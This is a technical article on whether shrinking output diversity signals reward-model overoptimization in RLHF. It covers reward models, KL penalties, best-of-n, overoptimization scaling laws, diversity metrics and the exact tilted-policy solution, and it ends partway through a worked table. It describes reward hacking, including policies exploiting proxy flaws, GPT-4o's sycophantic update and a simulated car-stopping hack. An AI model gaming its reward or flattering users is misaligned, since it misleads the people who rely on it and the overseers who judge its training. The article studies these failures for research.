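# Loss of output diversity as a sign of reward-model overoptimization

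## Proxy rewards, true quality and the claim to be tested

Reward-model overoptimization is a failure in the training of language models. A developer trains a model to score well on a learned measure of quality, and past some point the score keeps rising while the true quality stops improving or gets worse. Output diversity often falls in the same kind of training. The model's answers to a question grow more alike from one attempt to the next, and sometimes it falls back on a stock phrase whatever the question. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on post-training lists stock phrases and repetition among the marks of over-optimized early chat models, with a model that wrote "Javascript" over and over as an extreme case. Diversity is easier to measure than true quality, so its loss would be a useful sign of overoptimization. Whether it is one depends on how reward training works and on what "sign"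 means.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages. In the first, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good human-written answers. In the second, they collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one a human annotator preferred. In one pair that Liu and colleagues reproduce, two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma", the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second answer. Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

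From the pairs, developers train a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

A score difference of zero means that annotators choose each answer half the time, and a difference of two means that they choose y₁ about 88% of the time. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. The data therefore determine the differences between scores but not where zero lies, which matters when comparing two reward models.

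In the last stage a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model so that its answers earn more reward. The model in this role is the policy, a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. The model as it stood before this stage is the reference policy. The usual objective is the average of

r(x, y) − τ · KL(policy ‖ reference)

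where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference policy's. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy puts weight on answers that the reference policy would rarely give. The number τ sets the price of moving. The reasoning behind the penalty is that the reward model learned from answers much like the reference policy's, and its scores deserve less trust elsewhere.

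Best-of-n sampling optimizes a reward without any training. It draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. A larger n optimizes the reward more strongly. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log n − (n−1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Researchers often use this method because it separates the effect of selection from the quirks of a particular training run.

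### Proxy up, gold down

The reward that training raises is a proxy reward. It stands for the gold reward, the quality that people want. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes Ĵ(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π and J(π) for its average gold reward, and defines the characteristic event of overoptimization between two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training:

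Ĵ(πₜ₊₁) > Ĵ(πₜ) and J(πₜ₊₁) < J(πₜ)

The event requires the proxy reward to rise while the gold reward falls. If both rise, training is working, and if both fall, something else has broken. Wahi adds that the event does not cover all reward hacking, since a policy may exploit a flaw in the proxy from the start, or raise the proxy while the gold reward stays flat. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), defines overoptimization somewhat more broadly, as quality that first stops improving and eventually declines.

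The distance between the two rewards has a name as well, the signed proxy gap:

g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)

Wahi illustrates these quantities with a toy world of only five possible answers. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005. Their gold rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and their proxy rewards are 0, 0.45, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00. The proxy is nearly right about the three common answers and badly wrong about the two rare ones. Best-of-n selection by the proxy then gives the following averages, worked out here from Wahi's figures:

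| Answers drawn (n) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 | −0.008 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 | 0.096 |
| 64 | 0.933 | 0.354 | 0.579 |
| 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.900 |

Up to n = 8, the proxy's errors hardly matter, and selection more than doubles the gold reward. Beyond that, the rare answers that the proxy overrates appear often enough to be selected, and the gold reward ends below its starting point. The gap between proxy and gold reward was already widening from n = 1 to n = 8, while the gold reward was still rising. A growing gap is therefore weaker evidence of overoptimization than a fall in the gold reward.

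The size of the gap is also meaningful only if both rewards share a scale, as they do in the toy world, where both run from zero to one. Multiplying every proxy score by ten leaves the best-of-n answers unchanged but raises the gap at n = 8 from about 0.1 to about 7.1. Adding a constant to every proxy score shifts the gap by that constant, again with no change in behaviour. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the gold reward plus a constant. Its gap never closes, but it can never mislead selection because it ranks every answer correctly. Preference data do not determine a reward model's zero point, so a gap of 2 under one reward model cannot be compared with a gap of 1 under another. Subtracting the reference policy's own gap, g(π) − g(π₀), removes the offset but leaves the units arbitrary. Wahi advises reporting the proxy and gold rewards separately in any case.

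### Experiments with a model in place of people

Plotting gold reward against optimization requires scoring the policy at many points, and human labels cost too much for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They optimized a policy against a proxy alone, by PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with both models. They also shifted every reward model's scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, which removes the arbitrary offset. They deliberately made the gold model larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that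 a much larger gold model imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for the proxy to capture.

The proxy reward kept rising and the gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold reward:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α governs the early gain and β the decline that later outweighs it. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues doubt that the reinforcement-learning formula holds very near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

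Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves turned down later. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one of 1.2 billion, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy, because selection would partly favor noise, but it would never fall. They attribute most of the actual fall to answers outside the range the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This explanation depends on where the policy's answers lie, not on how much they differ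 from one another, so any link between lost diversity and overoptimization needs a separate argument.

Gao and colleagues also found that, at a given KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy reward than runs without it, but no higher gold reward. The penalty acted like early stopping, halting the policy sooner on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning requires much more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so no single KL value can serve as a warning threshold for all methods.

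Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy should move given the amount of preference data behind its proxy. Their model treats the gold rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of the answers relevant, the data hold M comparisons, and the policy has a KL budget K. The average gain in gold reward then obeys

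gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound combines two limits. First, a policy that moves by K can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, so the gain cannot exceed that from the best of about 2pM draws. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like log(pM), since a smaller K leaves information in the data unused and a larger K risks overoptimization. Ten times as much preference data therefore justifies raising K by at most about 2.3 nats.

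The experiments tested how peak gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M explained 99.0%, and the statistical test could not distinguish it from √(log M), although the test favoured √(log M) for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. The results are good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact exponent. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, without policy training or human preferences.

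Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO, IPO and SLiC, three methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure. Performance rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and configurations that allowed a large divergence performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates, though a quadratic in d fit them about equally well.

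### Why a training run has no gold reward to watch

In all these experiments, the gold reward was a model that the researchers could query as often as they liked. In an ordinary training run, it is human judgment, and Lambert notes that people are too expensive to query during training. Gao and colleagues note that annotators sometimes choose answers that only appear to match what they want, an error that no experiment with a gold model can reveal.

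There are substitutes for measuring true quality directly, but each has a weakness. Lambert recounts that Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one of them and scored it with both. A fall in the second model's score is good evidence of overoptimization. But the two halves share annotators and their habits, so a preference for long answers would inflate both scores. Researchers can also check beforehand how often the proxy agrees with gold labels on a fixed set of pairs. According to *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), this agreement does not measure how the proxy's mistakes affect a policy whose answers keep changing. Collecting training statistics does not help much either. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between a checkpoint's training loss and its win rate.

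In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's account of the company's postmortem, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards. The problem did not show up in offline benchmarks, which looked good, or in A/B tests, where users preferred the new version. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy.

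Signs that a team can compute from the policy's own outputs, without human involvement, are therefore appealing. These include the KL divergence, the length of answers, the policy's entropy (its average uncertainty about the next token), and the similarity among several answers to one prompt.

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that loss of diversity is a sign of overoptimization can mean three things. The weakest version is that policies past the peak of the gold reward have also lost diversity. A stronger version is that diversity falls before the gold reward does, early enough for someone to act. The strongest and most useful version is that loss of diversity distinguishes overoptimization from healthy training, so a policy that is still improving shows less of it or none. The second version can be true without the third, because if diversity drops early in every run, the drop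 precedes any overoptimization but gives no reason to stop a particular run.

Not all practitioners who watch entropy closely make the claim. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of failures in reinforcement-learning runs, recommends monitoring entropy for early warning that a model is ceasing to explore. It puts reward-driven failure in a separate family, defined by the reward diverging from an independent held-out measure.

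*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that narrowing comes first. On its account, a more conservative setting in DPO training (a higher penalty on moving away from the reference policy) leaves the policy with low entropy. The policy's answers then fall in regions where the reward model is uncertain, and later training against that reward model leads to hacking sooner. The theoretical support for the first step is shaky. The proposition is that entropy falls as the penalty rises, but the proof sketch establishes the opposite, so the argument has to rest on the paper's experiments.

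Healthy training also reduces output diversity, which is a difficulty for the strongest form of the claim. *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on training agents for long research tasks, reports that entropy naturally decreases as a policy improves, and it separates ordinary convergence from premature collapse. Its rule detects collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy occurs together with a plateau in the reward.

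Three terms from medicine apply directly to a sign of this kind. Sensitivity is the share of overoptimized runs in which the sign appears. Specificity is the share of healthy runs in which it stays absent. Lead time is how long the sign appears before the gold reward peaks. If the peak is at step 600, a sign at step 400 has a lead time of 200 steps, and a sign at step 700 has a lead time of minus 100. To show that narrowing accompanies overoptimization, a study needs to measure sensitivity. Showing that narrowing comes first requires lead time, and showing that it distinguishes overoptimized runs from healthy ones requires specificity as well.

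High sensitivity alone is easy to achieve. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a computing platform on which 60% of RLHF runs hacked their reward and 40% were healthy. One rule stopped every RLHF run at a fixed point, so it caught all the hacking runs but also stopped all the healthy ones. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 64.5% for this rule, which is about what one gets by also counting healthy non-RLHF jobs, which the rule never stopped. A second rule stopped runs whose training loss had levelled off. It caught only 38% of the hacking runs, because the loss levels off at similar points in hacking and healthy runs.

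An alarm's reliability also depends on how common overoptimization is. If 10 of 100 runs overoptimized, a diversity signal with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity would raise 9 correct alarms and 27 false ones. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the share of hacking runs in the simulation to 20%, only 20% of the fixed-point rule's alarms were correct.

Their own method stops a run after two consecutive declines in a held-out quality score. It caught 99% of the hacking runs with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, but on synthetic curves that they had built to rise and fall. The method gives no advance warning. With an evaluation every 15% of the run, the alarm comes at least 15% of the run after quality peaks, noise aside. The method also requires an independent measure of quality, which ordinary training often lacks.

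## What falls when diversity falls

Some measures of diversity use the probabilities that a policy assigns to tokens, and others compare its finished outputs with each other. The same policy can become more diverse by one measure and less diverse by another.

### Entropy, per token and per output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Policy entropy is the uncertainty in that choice. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, give the standard formula, where v runs over the vocabulary:

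Hₜ = −Σᵥ π(v | prompt, earlier tokens) · log π(v | prompt, earlier tokens)

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when one token is certain and about 0.69 nats when two tokens each have probability one half. Researchers usually report the average over all positions in the sampled outputs. This takes almost no extra compute, because training already computes the probabilities.

Average per-token entropy can badly misrepresent how varied the outputs are. Suppose a policy writes 300-token stories, picking one of 20 subjects with equal probability at one position, and the subject determines every other token. It produces 20 different stories, but its average entropy is only log(20)/300, or about 0.01 nats. Another policy that always writes the same story, but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at every position, has an average entropy about 70 times higher. In image models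 that add noise of a fixed size at every step, policy entropy stays constant regardless of how varied the images are.

One can also compute entropy over whole outputs, −Σ π(y | x) log π(y | x), summing over every possible output y. This equals the expected sum of the token entropies along an output, so it tends to grow with length. Whole-output entropy still has the synonym problem, since the policy with one story scores 208 nats and the policy with 20 stories scores 3.

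Semantic entropy groups outputs by meaning before computing the entropy. The formula is −Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ), where P(Cᵢ) is the probability that an output falls in group Cᵢ. For mathematics problems, Cao and colleagues group solutions by their final answer, so ten correct solutions that use different methods count as one group. For stories or advice, a person or a model has to group the outputs by meaning.

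Cao and colleagues also weight each sampled solution by its probability, which is unreliable for long texts. A solution with a log-probability of −200 outweighs one at −250 by a factor of e⁵⁰, so a single sample can determine the result. Counting the samples in each group avoids this and still reflects probability, because likely solutions are sampled more often. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the number of different final answers among k samples.

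Token entropy is not a substitute for measuring the diversity of outputs. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the diversity of token predictions from the diversity of outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

### Comparing finished outputs

The oldest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and the distinct-n score is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number. Long texts repeat common words, so the score falls with length. A corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, divides the number of different n-grams, U, by the number one would expect from T random draws out of a vocabulary of size V:

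EAD = U / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ])

With V = 100,000, the expected number is 995 for 1,000 draws and about 63,200 for 100,000 draws. *RLCD* (2023), a paper on a method for training models from simulated preferences, controls for length differently. It counts n-grams in a fixed sample of 10,000 words and takes at most 20 words from any output, so most of a long output is ignored.

No word count can recognize a paraphrase. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that lexical diversity can rise while semantic diversity falls. To measure the latter, researchers use text embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For K outputs with embeddings e₁, …, e_K, the mean pairwise distance is

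D = 1 − (average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs i < j)

The embedding-based diversity score is zero when all the outputs have the same embedding and near one when they are unrelated. The score depends on the embedding model. Karouzos and colleagues added a second, code-aware model for programs, and *ORPO* (2024), which introduced a preference-training method, used an embedding model with a 2,048-token input limit.

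Mean distance also changes little in the early stages of a collapse, which is a drawback in a signal meant to give early warning. If a policy has m equally common and completely unrelated answers, the expected distance is 1 − 1/m. A drop from 100 answers to 10 lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.90, while a drop from 10 to 2 lowers it to 0.50.

The Vendi score does not flatten out in this way. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers convert the entropy of a population into an effective number of species. The calculation starts from a K × K matrix of similarities between outputs, with ones on the diagonal, and divides it by K. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_K of the result are nonnegative and add up to one, so they have an entropy like any probability distribution:

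Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Four identical outputs score 1 and four unrelated outputs score 4. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and score about 1.75. The score can be no better than the similarity function it uses. Karouzos and colleagues point out that when the score uses the same embeddings as the mean distance, agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

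Another measure uses a classifier to estimate whether one output in each pair implies or contradicts the other. The score rises with contradictions and falls with implications. This measure can detect differences of opinion that embeddings miss, but an incoherent policy that contradicts itself also scores as diverse.

Some training methods already compute one more candidate signal. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several outputs for each prompt and scores each by how far its reward r lies from the group's average:

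advantage = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The standard deviation in the denominator measures the spread of rewards, not the spread of outputs. If each reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a fraction p are correct, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). It is 0.50 when 8 of 16 answers are correct, 0.24 when 15 are, and zero when all are, even if the 16 solutions have nothing else in common. Two solutions that differ in a single digit can have the maximum reward spread, if that digit makes one correct and the other wrong. A fall in reward spread therefore often means only that the policy has become consistently right or consistently wrong on a task.

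### One prompt or many

Each of these measures of finished outputs applies to a set, and the choice of set matters as much as the formula. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, separate two cases. With D for any diversity measure and N prompts:

- within-prompt diversity: compute D on the outputs for each prompt, then average over the N prompts
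- across-prompt diversity: take one output for each prompt and compute D on those N outputs

For example, two policies might each sample four last lines for a story about a sailor and four for one about a baker.

| | Sailor | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | "He found the island." (four times) | "She sold the shop." (four times) |
| Policy B | "He sailed home." "Her ship came back." "The crew returned." "They reached their own harbour." | "She walked home." "His brother came back." "The family returned." "They all met again." |

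Policy A has one fixed ending for each prompt. Policy B varies its wording but ends every story with a homecoming. For simplicity, we assign a similarity of 1 to identical endings, 0.8 to different endings on the same theme, and 0 to endings on different themes.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words, within a prompt | 25% | 100% | B |
| Mean distance, within a prompt | 0 | 0.20 | B |
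| Mean distance, across prompts | 1.00 | 0.20 | A |
| Mean distance, all eight lines | 0.57 | 0.20 | A |
| Vendi score, all eight lines | 2.0 | 2.2 | B |

The mean distance reverses its ranking of the two policies when the comparison moves from within prompts to across prompts. In the last two rows, the mean distance and the Vendi score rank the policies differently, although both use the same eight lines and the same similarities. The Vendi score adds up many small differences in wording, which together outweigh one large difference in theme. A monitor that pools outputs from many prompts could therefore show policy B as healthier or less healthy than the other policy, depending on which formula it uses.

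Real models also produce such reversals. *ORPO* reports that Phi-2, a small language model, gave less varied answers to each prompt after ORPO training than after DPO, but more varied answers across prompts. In the summarization experiments of Kirk and colleagues, the RLHF policy had much lower within-prompt diversity than the supervised model by word and embedding measures, but the gap across prompts was far smaller. A monitor that measures diversity only within each prompt could miss an attractor output, a phrase or theme that recurs across unrelated prompts.

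Summaries of the literature easily lose this distinction, because two studies that both report "reduced diversity" may have measured different things. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) sorts post-training studies by the level at which they measure diversity (such as lexical, semantic or conceptual) and by whether they compare outputs within or across prompts.

### Narrowing and displacement

Outputs can become less varied, which is narrowing, or move away from the reference policy's outputs, which is displacement. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in gold reward to answers outside the range the proxy had learned from, and a policy can produce such answers without narrowing.

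Wahi's toy world with five answers shows displacement with almost no loss of diversity. The reference policy gives its most common answer 50% of the time. After best-of-8 selection, the most common answer is a different one, which the reference policy gives 16% of the time. Entropy over the five answers falls only from 1.14 to 1.11 nats, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.1 nats.

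The KL divergence cannot separate the two kinds of change. It splits exactly into two terms:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = −(entropy of the policy) − (policy's average of log reference probability)

The first term grows as the policy narrows, and the second grows as it moves to answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Suppose one number describes each output, such as its formality, and the reference policy's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A policy whose outputs are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s then has a KL divergence of ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²). Moving the mean by 1 without changing the spread gives 0.5 nats. Keeping the mean at 0 and changing the standard deviation to either 0.40 or 1.77 also gives about 0.5 nats. The same KL divergence can therefore occur with less diversity, the same diversity or more.

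A KL penalty does not reliably preserve diversity either. When Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty in their summarization runs, within-prompt diversity fell.

Friedman and Dieng distinguish measures that need a reference set from those that do not. The Vendi score needs none, and it would give the same value to two equally varied sets of outputs on different subjects. The Fréchet distance, a reference-based measure common in image generation, fits one normal distribution to the embeddings of the outputs and another to those of the reference set, then measures the distance between them. It detects displacement but, like KL, combines it with changes in spread in a single number.

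Even the mean pairwise distance can fall when training shifts all outputs in the same direction without making them less varied. Two outputs with unrelated embeddings have a cosine distance of 1. If training adds the same component to both embeddings, perhaps from a stock greeting, and this component is as large as the rest of each embedding and unrelated to it, the distance falls to 0.5. The outputs still differ from each other in all the same ways. To separate displacement from loss of spread, a study can report two numbers. The distance between the two policies' average embeddings measures displacement, and the average squared distance of outputs from their own policy's average measures spread. This works only if the embeddings keep their original lengths, since rescaling them to length one brings the problem back.

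### Why scores for single outputs miss narrowing

Reward models, unit tests and most benchmarks score one output at a time. If a hundred different answers all deserve a score of 0.9, a policy that uses all hundred and a policy that repeats one of them have the same average and distribution of scores. No fixed rule for scoring single outputs can distinguish the two policies, because they differ in how their outputs relate to one another. A policy's log-probability for each output does reflect diversity, since its average is the negative of the policy's entropy, but it doesn't measure the output's quality.

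Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, describes this as one case of a more general failure. A measurement is blind to a failure if it gives the same values as it would for a healthy system and no other deployed measurement reveals the problem. In the paper's case study of mode collapse, a policy converges on a small region of outputs that the reward favours. The reward improves, the KL divergence levels off, and each output scores well because it is good on the dimensions measured. The loss appears only in properties of the whole distribution, such as output diversity, coverage of tasks and robustness to rephrased prompts. Bajaj adds that a judge model can partly detect the collapse if it is instructed to assess diversity.

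The case study draws on known phenomena and includes no new experiment. As an observed example, Bajaj cites Pandey's study of agents, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. Bajaj also assumes that teams track only loss, reward and benchmark scores during training, but many track entropy too.

Bajaj calls blindness structural when no function of the available signals could reveal the failure, and incidental when a suitable monitor exists but nobody has deployed it. By these definitions, blindness to mode collapse is incidental, because anyone can sample several outputs and compare them, although the paper presents it as structural. Bajaj's table of cases lists reward hacking separately, with human preference evaluation as its remedy, and lists the diversity probe only as a remedy for mode collapse. The paper therefore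 supports measuring diversity to detect narrowing, but does not claim that the probe would detect a fall in true quality.

### Settings that change the result

Sampling temperature T controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.6, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 becomes roughly 0.8 against 0.2. When T is near zero, almost any policy seems to have no diversity among its responses to the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues measured diversity at T = 1, while Karouzos and colleagues used T = 0.6 for every model, although the recommended setting for their base model was 1.0. The absolute values from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

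High temperatures have the opposite problem, because nonsense also counts as diverse. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found that a base model looked most diverse by embedding distance even though very few of its programs were valid. So they proposed counting the different programs that run without errors and dividing by the number of samples. Their pairwise version is meant to be less sensitive to the number of valid programs, but it counts a working program and a broken one as different. Eight copies of one working program and eight broken programs score 0.53, and replacing the broken ones with more copies of the working one lowers the score to zero, even though both sets contain only one distinct working program.

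The number of samples limits what any measure can detect. Sixteen draws from a policy with 1,000 equally likely answers contain 15.9 distinct answers on average, and sixteen draws from a policy with 100 contain 14.9, so a tenfold loss of variety barely changes the count. The count falls clearly only when about ten answers remain, where it averages 8.1. The Vendi score also cannot exceed the number of samples. Scores from different runs are therefore comparable only if they are computed from the same number of samples.

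Kirk and colleagues note that RLHF models tend to write longer outputs and that most diversity measures change with length. If reward training makes answers longer, the added length may partly explain a measured change in diversity. In early experiments on instruction following, they found no meaningful differences in diversity between models, and suspected that their measures were better suited to short texts such as summaries.

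Measuring diversity in a reasoning model also requires choosing whether to include the long chain of reasoning it writes before the answer. If the reasoning is included, average token entropy mostly reflects the reasoning. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token answer, all at 0.4 nats, the answer's entropy could fall to zero and the average would fall only to 0.39. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before measuring, so their results describe final answers and don't show how varied the reasoning was.

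They also tested models with the reasoning switched off and concluded that this did not restore diversity, but their detailed results are less uniform. For summaries of Reddit posts, the final reasoning model's mean embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose on two sets of news articles, but summary quality dropped sharply on at least one of them, so some of the added diversity may come from bad summaries.

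## Why reward training narrows outputs even when the reward is right

Reward training can narrow a policy even when the proxy reward and the gold reward agree on every answer. The reason is easiest to see by ignoring the training algorithm and looking at the policy that would solve the usual training problem exactly. That policy has a simple formula, from which we can derive how gold reward, KL divergence and entropy each change as optimization gets stronger.

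### The exact solution

Take a single prompt, and let r̂(y) be the proxy reward of an answer y, r(y) its gold reward and π₀ the reference policy. The usual objective is the average of r̂ minus τ times the KL divergence from π₀. The policy that maximizes it is

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ · r̂(y)) / Z(λ), with λ = 1/τ

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's proxy reward. It then divides by Z(λ), the sum of π₀(y) · exp(λ · r̂(y)) over all answers, so that the new probabilities add up to one. At λ = 0 the formula returns the reference policy. A large λ means a weak penalty and strong optimization.

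*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an identity that proves the formula. For any policy π,

τ log Z − [average of r̂ − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)] = τ · KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The left side is the constant τ log Z minus π's score on the objective. The right side is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_λ, so no other policy scores as high. The proof requires Z to be finite, which sufficiently heavy-tailed rewards can prevent.

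In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the solution is the posterior.

λ can also stand for training time. If every answer had its own freely adjustable probability, an idealized update called the natural policy gradient, run with no penalty at all, would pass through the same family of policies, with λ growing in proportion to the time spent training.

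### Three derivatives

The logarithm of the formula is log π_λ(y) = log π₀(y) + λ · r̂(y) − log Z(λ). The derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the average proxy reward under the current policy, so

d log π_λ(y) / dλ = r̂(y) − average of r̂

An answer gains probability while its proxy reward is above the current average and loses probability once the average has overtaken it. For any fixed property f(y) of the answers, the average of f therefore changes at the rate Σ π_λ(y) · f(y) · (r̂(y) − average of r̂). That sum is the covariance of f and r̂ under the current policy. Putting the gold reward in place of f gives the first result:

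d(gold) / dλ = Cov(r, r̂)

Putting r̂ itself in place of f shows that the average proxy reward rises at the rate Var(r̂), which is never negative.

The KL divergence from the reference policy is the average of log π_λ − log π₀, which equals λ times the average of r̂, minus log Z. Differentiating produces the average of r̂ twice, with opposite signs, and what remains is

d(KL) / dλ = λ · Var(r̂)

Entropy equals minus the KL divergence minus the average of log π₀, so its derivative follows from the other results:

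d(entropy) / dλ = −λ · Var(r̂) − Cov(log π₀, r̂)

The first equation implies that gold reward rises while the two rewards are positively correlated among the policy's current answers, and peaks where their covariance reaches zero. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states the same condition for a proxy that improves while the true value saturates or falls. The covariance usually starts out positive, because a proxy uncorrelated with quality on the reference policy's answers would be of little use. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases its account of reward hacking on this initial correlation and its breakdown elsewhere. In its traffic simulation, the hacking policy made cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps. Human drivers almost never do this, so a correlation that held for ordinary driving did not have to hold for this behavior.

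The gold reward does not appear in the entropy equation. Two training runs with the same reference policy and the same proxy pass through identical policies, whatever the gold reward is. At every λ, they have the same entropy and the same value of any other measure that depends only on the policy's outputs, such as embedding distance or the Vendi score. This holds even if the gold reward peaks early in one run and never peaks in the other. Diversity could still be useful evidence of overoptimization on average if the answers that real proxies overrate tend to have something in common, such as being few and repetitive. That would be an empirical regularity about reward models, and it does not follow from the mathematics of optimization.

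The first term of the entropy equation, which is multiplied by λ, always reduces entropy. The effect of the second term depends on which answers the proxy scores highest. If the reference policy already favors those answers, entropy falls from the start. If they are rarer answers, entropy rises at first, because probability moves from common answers to uncommon ones and evens out the distribution. A uniform reference policy gives every answer the same probability, so the second term is zero and entropy falls at every λ above zero. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses such a case to study the "hacking threshold", the point at which more optimization starts to hurt. Its reference distribution is uniform over a number x, and the proxy reward is x. Entropy in that example falls steadily both before and after the threshold.

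### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs. The reference policy gives an ordinary output with probability 0.700, a good one with probability 0.299 and an exploiting one with probability 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The proxy is right about the first two and badly wrong about the third. The formula then gives these values, with entropy and KL divergence in nats:

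| λ | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 2.05 | 2.81 |
| Gold reward | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.55 | −0.14 | −0.81 |
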